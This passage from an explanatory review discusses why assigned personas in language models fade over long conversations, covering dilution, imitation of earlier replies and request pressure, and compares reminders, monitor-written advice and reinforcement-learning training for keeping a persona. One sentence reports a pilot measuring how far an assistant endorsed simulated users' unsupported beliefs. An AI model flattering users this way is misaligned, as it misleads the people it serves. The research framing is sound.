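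A model's default manner may itself change during a conversation. Ding and colleagues found that after long coding sessions, many models became more personal and opinionated when asked to set the coding aside and answer an unrelated question. *The Assistant Axis* found that coding keeps models near their default, but it measured replies to the coding requests themselves. A model might well remain a standard assistant while it fixes a bug and then speak more freely about its favourite language. So if a persona faded late in such a session, the model might not return to the manner it has in a fresh chat.

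A pull towards the model's default personality also doesn't explain the timing. The model's training is the same in round 50 as in round 1, so something in the conversation has to change before the assigned personality fades.

### Imitation of the conversation so far

An assigned personality can fade partly because the model's earlier replies accumulate in its input and serve as examples for the next one. If a travel assistant has asked five plain questions about dates and budgets, a sixth plain question fits the pattern, even though the system prompt instructs it to be warm.

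Robinette and colleagues tested this by editing the conversation history. Each conversation began with a user message that gave an instruction, such as to answer in bullet points or to end each reply with the word "friend". The researchers filled the later rounds with questions and answers from a public collection, then changed the answers so that either all of them followed the instruction or all of them broke it. For comparison, they ran the same conversations without the instruction. The table shows how often Llama3 70B's next reply followed the style instructions.

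| Earlier replies | Instruction in first message | 10 rounds | 25 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow it | Yes | 90.8% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| All break it | Yes | 61.5% | 37.7% | 21.5% |
| All follow it | No | 42.3% | 52.3% | 57.7% |
| All break it | No | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.5% |

The two kinds of history were almost the same length at 50 rounds, about 4,700 and 4,900 tokens, so dilution can't explain the gap between 88.5% and 21.5%. When the earlier replies were good examples, compliance hardly fell as the conversation grew to five times its length. At 50 rounds, good examples without any instruction worked better than the instruction with bad examples.

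Gemma2 27B was less stable. Even with a perfect history, its compliance with the style rules fell from 80.8% at 10 rounds to 59.2% at 50, so bad examples were not the only cause. In another test, the researchers inserted one reply that broke the rule, let the model write the next four replies, and then tested it. Gemma2's answers followed the style rules 83.8% of the time in 10-round conversations but only 1.5% of the time in 50-round ones. One bad example may matter little until the instruction is far back in the conversation. Llama3 70B, however, recovered from the lapse at every length.

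These were formatting rules, given in a user message instead of a system prompt. Personality may fade more gradually than these figures suggest, because a slightly less friendly reply is a less obvious bad example than a reply without bullet points.

Imitation should also affect traits unequally, because only some of them leave examples behind. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but met requirements every time. In controls with padding of equal length, the content of the added text accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. Each reply that meets a requirement becomes an example for the next, while a reply that avoids something forbidden looks like any other. A talkative assistant could likewise keep joking because its earlier replies contain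 jokes, but a reserved assistant's earlier replies would not show that it was avoiding them.

A lapse doesn't always lead to more lapses. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), coding agents that had broken an instruction once followed it in 55% of the functions they wrote afterwards. The first lapse typically came early in the session, at about the fourth function. An agent that only copied its latest output would have returned to following the instruction much less often.

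The other speaker's messages also give the agent examples to imitate. In the self-chats by Li and colleagues, the agent gradually lost its own persona and took on its partner's. An agent with a formal prompt might, for instance, pick up the simulated user's slang. But agents also drifted when the partner had no assigned persona, so drift doesn't require a conflicting persona. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2024 experiment by Frisch and Giulianelli in which GPT-3.5 agents with different personality profiles talked to each other. The profiles differed in how consistent they remained and in how much the agents adapted their language to their partner's. In the newer paper's own debates between different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to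 influence.

A talkative assistant might become terser by imitating a traveller who answers every question in three words. But imitation can't explain the results of *Persistent Personas?*, where the characters became more like the baseline even though both received the same user messages.

A model's tendency to imitate its own replies should also have helped the persona last. The interviews began with replies in character, but the persona still faded, though later than in task conversations. Imitation can make a small change grow, but something else has to cause the first neutral replies.

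### Pressure from the current request

Tasks are one cause of neutral replies. When a user asks for an itinerary, the model has to provide times, places and a sensible order while keeping up the persona. It may reply neutrally even if the persona text is recent and every earlier reply was in character.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) isolates this effect by using single messages, with no earlier conversation to dilute the instruction or provide bad examples. When models had to do a task and follow a formatting instruction at the same time, compliance with the formatting fell by 2% to 21%. It fell most for instructions about the end of a reply. The trip planner must end each reply with a short emotional reaction, so a demanding step could make it skip the reaction in the first round.

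Models can fail to follow an instruction they can repeat. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions perfectly in 61% of cases, and most of its other attempts were close, so its failures came mainly from not applying the instructions. In one example, the model had to keep some information private, but its attention was mostly on the latest request, which called for a detailed answer. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a demanding request from that of a neglected prompt, because the request may be why the prompt gets so little weight.

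If the current request is the main reason a personality fades, the personality should return as soon as a request leaves room for it. A travel assistant that wrote a flat itinerary would sound warm again when the traveller mentioned her anniversary. *Persistent Personas?* offers some support for this, because answers to its test questions showed little consistent difference whether tasks or an interview came first. But the answers were worse after either than with no history, so the persona did not recover completely. The current request also can't explain why task replies kept getting worse when the requests came in shuffled order.

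### An experiment to separate the causes

In an ordinary booking, the possible causes increase together. When the assistant writes the itinerary, the context is longest, the history contains the most neutral replies, and the request is the most demanding. Under any of the explanations, we would expect warmth to drop at that point.

Comparing tasks with interviews only slightly narrows down the possible explanations. Dilution predicts that the personality will fade equally in tasks and interviews of the same length. A return to the default predicts a sharper decline in tasks if practical requests keep prompting the model to use its trained manner. Imitation also predicts this, because tasks produce more neutral replies for the model to copy. Pressure from the current request predicts that task replies will be less in character from the first round, but not that they will keep getting worse.

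A researcher could distinguish between the explanations by editing a finished conversation and asking the model for one more reply. Suppose a sarcastic travel assistant has completed ten rounds of planning. The researcher changes one thing at a time, makes the same change in a conversation without a persona, and has people rate the new replies for sarcasm without knowing which version they came from. The table shows the difference in sarcasm between the two assistants that each explanation, taken alone, predicts.

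| Change | Dilution | Return to default | Imitation | Current request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant text to the history | Smaller gap | No change | Little change | No change |
| Rewrite earlier replies in a neutral voice, at equal length | No change | No change | Smaller gap | No change |
| End with small talk instead of a task | No change | Larger gap | No change | Larger gap |
| Use a patient persona instead of a sarcastic one | Same proportion lost | Smaller proportion lost | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

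For the last row, the researcher would also need first-round ratings of each persona on its own trait to calculate what proportion of the gap had disappeared. The rewritten replies would have to keep every date, price and question, so that only their manner differed.

Tests should also combine the changes, because the causes may depend on each other. Gemma2 27B's response to a single lapse suggests that neutral replies weaken the persona more in a long conversation than in a short one. Combining two conversation lengths, two versions of the earlier replies and two final messages would give eight conversations per persona. Most developers could run them without access to the model's internals, by editing the history they send with each request.

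## Reminders and training that keep a personality active

A developer can try to keep a personality active without knowing exactly why it fades. The simplest way is a reminder, which puts text about the persona close to the next reply. Reminders work with commercial models because, unlike split-softmax and activation limits, they don't require access to the model's internal calculations. Training takes far more computation, but it could make the personality depend less on where the persona text appears.

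### An experiment with five kinds of reminder

In September 2026, Leins and colleagues published a comparison of five kinds of reminder. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The student had either high or moderate symptoms, and the two persona prompts differed only in words such as "often" and "sometimes". DeepSeek also played the friend, who asked short questions and kept the conversation on lectures, group work and homework.

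The reminders had three kinds of content. Full reinjection repeated the whole persona prompt. A short reminder used two fixed sentences to tell the model to remember its persona and continue in a way that reflected it. For behaviour-specific instruction, a separate monitor model wrote new advice based on the latest messages.

The first two kinds each came in two versions. The fixed-schedule version gave reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24, and the drift-triggered version gave one only when the student's symptom score had changed too much. The behaviour-specific instruction was always drift-triggered. A sixth group received no reminders. Each combination of condition, model and symptom level had 25 conversations of 28 turns, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

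### One checkpoint, from rating to reply

The researchers checked the student's behaviour after every four turns. Suppose a high-symptom student scored 27 at turn 4 and has now reached turn 12. With invented scores, the behaviour-specific method works like this:

1. Four judges, which are the same four models, separately read turns 9 to 12 without the persona text. Each rates 18 symptoms from 0 to 3.
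2. A program averages the four ratings for each symptom and adds up the averages, which gives a total between 0 and 54. Here the total is 20.
3. The program compares this with the student's score at turn 4. The difference is 7 points, and the trigger for high-symptom students is 4.31, so the student will get an instruction.
4. The monitor, another copy of DeepSeek, receives the persona text, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's rating at turn 4 with its rating now. Restlessness, for example, has dropped from 2.25 to 0.75.
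5. The monitor writes two to four sentences of advice. If the friend has just asked about group work, it might tell the student to mention getting up and wandering around while the others were planning.
6. The program adds the advice to the student's input for the next reply only. The friend never receives it, and the program removes it afterwards.

The judges then rate turns 13 to 16 in the same way. The target is always the student's own behaviour in the first four turns, so the method corrects drift but doesn't improve a persona that the student played badly from the start.

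### How much the reminders helped

| Condition | Median number of reminders | Mean score, turns 1–4 | Mean score, turns 25–28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, drift-triggered | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full reinjection, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
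| Full reinjection, drift-triggered | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific, drift-triggered | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The percentages come from a statistical model of the period after turn 8, when reminders could first have an effect. In that period, students without reminders lost 2.39 points per checkpoint, and those given behaviour-specific instruction lost 0.32.

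The percentages leave out a steep early drop that happened in all six conditions. Over the whole conversation, students without reminders lost 19.9 points and those with behaviour-specific instruction lost 7.7, or 61% less. By the same measure, full reinjection prevented about a third of the loss and the short reminder about a fifth. At a rate of 0.32 points per checkpoint, students with behaviour-specific instruction lost only about 1.6 of their 7.7 points after turn 8. The method mostly held the persona at a level it had already fallen to, so starting it before turn 8 might work better.

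Reminders triggered by drift did no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule, even though students typically received more of the triggered ones. Leins and colleagues suggest that a trigger reacts too late, because it sends a reminder only after the persona has faded. A more sensitive trigger might do better, but it would send even more reminders.

Full reinjection slowed the drift slightly more than the short reminder did. The difference was significant across all conversations combined but not within either symptom level. For students with moderate symptoms, the short reminder did not significantly slow the drift. A short reminder may be enough for a vivid persona but too vague for a subtle one, though the experiment did not test this directly.

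The effect of a single reminder was also brief. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points between checkpoints with a full reinjection between them, and fell by 5.19 points between those without one. The second figure includes the steep early drop, so the comparison exaggerates the contrast. But extra runs with five reminders instead of three also suggest that the effect fades quickly. At turn 24, students on the five-reminder schedule scored 4.59 points higher than those on the three-reminder schedule, but only the five-reminder group had just received a reinjection. At turn 28, when both groups had just received one, the difference was only about 0.3 points. The table's final scores for the fixed schedules therefore show the persona at a favourable moment.

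All these results are averages over the four models, and the researchers publish no separate results for each, so a designer can't tell whether GPT-5.5 needs reminders as much as the much smaller Qwen model does.

### Why the 87% needs caution

The monitor based its advice on the same 18 ratings the researchers used to measure success. If the judges' rating for restlessness was low, the monitor could prompt the student to be restless, and the judges would then rate restlessness again. Some of the improvement may come from mentioning the right symptoms rather than from playing a more convincing student. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this. They used no human raters, and they did not measure whether the conversations sounded natural or relied on stereotypes. A fairer test would have people rate the student on qualities the monitor had no information about.

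Behaviour-specific instruction also differed from full reinjection in several ways at once. The monitor received the recent conversation, the target ratings and the current ratings, and it wrote a new instruction each time. A monitor with only the persona text and the last four messages might have done just as well, which would make the ratings unnecessary. The method might also work on a fixed schedule, which the researchers did not try.

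Finally, this was open chat on a subject that suited the persona. The student had no steps to complete and no rule for when to stop, and almost any question about homework gave it a chance to be distracted. A travel assistant has to show its personality while also asking about the budget. Advice that works well in a chat about school could lead the assistant to make that question longer or leave it out.

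### Reminders that stay in the conversation

Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after one reply, but Ding and colleagues left theirs in the history. Ding's team tried to return models to their default manner after long coding sessions by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and gave an example of a correctly formatted reply.

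In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the exchange raised the average score for keeping to the default manner from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. In a larger set of sessions, the effect was still close to the maximum about 100 messages later. Restating the session's goal had a much smaller effect, which faded. A reminder's effect may therefore last much longer if the developer leaves the reminder in the conversation, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

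Exchanges with the same structure about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the improvement did not depend on the reminder's description of the assistant. The reminder also came close to supplying answers to the test, because it included the statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and some of the questions asked about preferences.

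Repeating reminders may add little in a short conversation. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared a safety persona given once with grounding messages repeated over 12 turns. They found almost no difference in how far the assistant endorsed simulated users' unsupported beliefs. The pilot had only nine simulated users, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

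### Rewarding a model for staying in character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues first used prompts that reminded the model of its role at every step, and their program generated a new reply if one didn't keep to that role. The models still contradicted their personas, so the researchers turned to training.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. The score came from a larger model that judged whether each line fitted the persona. For a conversation with $T$ lines by the trained model, the consistency score is

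$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $P$ is the persona text, $r_t$ is line $t$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the two consistent and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.8 means that four lines in five fitted the persona.

The researchers also measured whether a model's lines contradicted each other, but this was a poor guide to whether the model kept to its persona. In longer conversations, two of their three models contradicted their personas more often and themselves less often. This can happen when a model invents a hometown that contradicts its persona and then keeps giving the same one.

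They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately for three roles: a partner in casual conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient talking to a therapist.

| Role | Consistency before training | After training | Inconsistent lines, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 0.619 | 0.981 | 38.1% → 1.9% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.994 | 17.6% → 0.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.904 | 34.3% → 9.6% |

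The researchers summarise this as a reduction of over 55% in inconsistency. The nearest figure in their results is a 58.5% rise in the conversation partner's consistency score. The share of inconsistent lines fell by more, by between 72% (for the patient) and 97% (for the student).

The patient's persona still weakened in longer conversations. After training, its consistency was 0.953 in 10-line conversations and 0.877 in 60-line ones, compared with 0.738 and 0.571 before training. Each score is an average over a whole conversation, so the last lines of the long ones may have been less consistent than the average. Simpler training, in which the model only imitated example conversations, worked almost as well for the conversation partner but left the patient less consistent than before.

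As in the ADHD experiment, the method was evaluated on the same measure it was designed to improve. That measure can penalise reasonable change. One simulated patient, a construction manager called Henry, hid his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admitted that he was afraid people would find out he was less "put together" than he pretended. The judge marked this line as inconsistent with his persona, although therapy is meant to help guarded patients open up. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discourage such justified changes. An assistant trained this way to be cheerful might stay cheerful when a traveller says she is flying to a funeral.

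The training kept the persona text in the prompt, so a designer could in principle still replace it. However, the researchers tested the trained models in new conversations with existing personas, so it is unclear how well the training carries over to a personality written later.

### Training a model to be one speaker

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained models to imitate particular people, using transcripts of appeal court hearings, school board meetings and council committee meetings. They then had the models hold simulated meetings. To measure drift, they trained a classifier to recognise each real speaker's language and compared how often it recognised the simulated speakers in the first and last tenths of a meeting.

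Training reduced the average change in recognition over a meeting from 12.8 percentage points to 8.0, and drift was smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons. These averages include both increases and decreases, and trained speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. The researchers think this is because later turns looked more like the training examples, which always included some preceding dialogue. The benefit also depended on the model, since the Llama model was already stable without training.

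These simulations did not test what happens when a conversation grows very long. Each speaker received only the most recent 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so the persona text never became a tiny part of the input.

Training of this kind also teaches the models procedure along with personality, because the transcripts contained motions and votes as well as each speaker's manner. When the agenda called for a vote, untrained speakers attempted one in 9% to 17% of cases, and trained speakers in 30% to 55%. This suits a simulated school board, but a company that trained an assistant on its friendliest booking agent's transcripts would also teach it how that agent handles bookings. The company couldn't then replace the personality or the booking procedure separately.

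Persona text in the prompt can make a trained model less convincing. Merrill and Srivastava's prompts for simulated speakers included a short statistical profile of the real person, with figures such as how often the person asked questions. When they removed the profile, the share of the trained speakers' turns that passed as the real person's rose from 64% to 89%. A developer who combines training with reminders should therefore check that the reminders still help.

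### Repeating one layer of a divided prompt

With a divided prompt, the program can insert the personality layer again as a reminder without repeating the goal, the steps or the restrictions. It is an inference that this would keep a task agent's personality active, because none of these experiments repeated the personality layer of a divided task prompt, although some did something similar.

Ding and colleagues tested the two halves of their reminder separately. They asked the models about preferences and also gave them a small task, to output one computer command with no introduction or formatting.

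| Inserted text | Default manner, 0–3 | Replies in the required format | Length compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about the assistant's identity | About 3.0 | About 30% | More than 20 times |
| Example of the required format | No recovery | About 95% | No longer |
| Both | About 3.0 | At least 93% | Up to 4.6 times |

Each half restored only its own part of the behaviour. This suggests that repeating a travel assistant's personality layer could restore its warmth but not a forgotten limit on question marks. However, the format example closely resembled the task, so it probably worked better than a general restatement of the rules would.

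An agent can lose its personality when the software stops sending the persona text. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul that began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had sent the persona text at the start of the session but left it out of every later request, although the conversation history was intact. In a reconstruction with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, the agent failed in 37 of 40 conversations when the software sent the persona text only at the start, and in none of 20 when it sent the text every time. Putting the text back restored Paul in every conversation where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five in which the agent had already begun to refer to Paul as someone else.

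The missing text in the original incident also contained instructions for the agent's scheduled checks, so this was not a clean test of a personality layer. It does suggest checking whether every request includes the persona text before adding any reminders. Missing persona text can be hard to notice. In ten conversations where the user didn't call the agent Paul, it chatted normally, but every time someone asked who it was, it said it was Claude.

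Repeating only the personality layer might also be safer than repeating the whole prompt, because the personality layer contains no task steps. If the travel assistant is about to write the itinerary and receives all its instructions again, starting with "ask for the dates", it may return to a step it has already finished.

Another option is to remind the model of its personality at each step without repeating its full description, as the trip planner's opinion slots already do. In the simulated meetings, when Merrill and Srivastava gave untrained speakers a timed agenda and had them write the time and agenda item before each contribution, the Llama speakers covered 95% of the agenda instead of 47%. They did not try this with personality. A travel assistant could write itself a short hidden note before each message, such as "suggest two neighbourhoods, gently", to recall both the step and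 the manner.

### What reminders cost

The cost in tokens depends on whether the reminders stay in the history. Suppose a booking takes 12 replies and the personality layer has 600 tokens. If the program inserts it before each reply and then removes it, the model processes 12 × 600 = 7,200 extra tokens. If every copy stays, each request also contains all the earlier copies, and the total is

$$600 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 12) = 46{,}800$$

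A single 78-token exchange that stays for all 12 replies adds only 936.

Monitoring requires more model calls. In the ADHD experiment, the judges completed 28 questionnaires per conversation, two for each reply by the student, and the monitor made its own calls as well. A product could use fewer questionnaires, since even a single judge's ratings were quite reliable (.90, compared with .97 for the average of four). But each check still takes time, and a traveller would have to wait for the monitor's advice before the next reply could begin.

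Reminders can also exaggerate a trait, because a fixed reminder prompts the model to show its personality even when it already is. One participant found the trip planner's high agent exhausting when it had received its keys only once, and it might become unbearable if it received them before every message. The monitor in the ADHD experiment could at least prompt for less of a symptom as well as more. Occasional reminders could instead make an assistant warm just after each one and flat in between, which may seem stranger than mild friendliness throughout.

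The most serious drawback of reminders for a task agent is that they can interfere with the current step, as in the overlong replies that followed the identity reminder when it was used alone. Ding and colleagues think the models treated the reminder as permission to add explanations. In a booking, a designer could send reminders before steps that leave room for personality, such as suggesting neighbourhoods, and omit them before steps with a strict format, such as the final confirmation. If a step needs both personality and a strict format, the reminder could include that step's rule, for example "be warm, and ask only one question".
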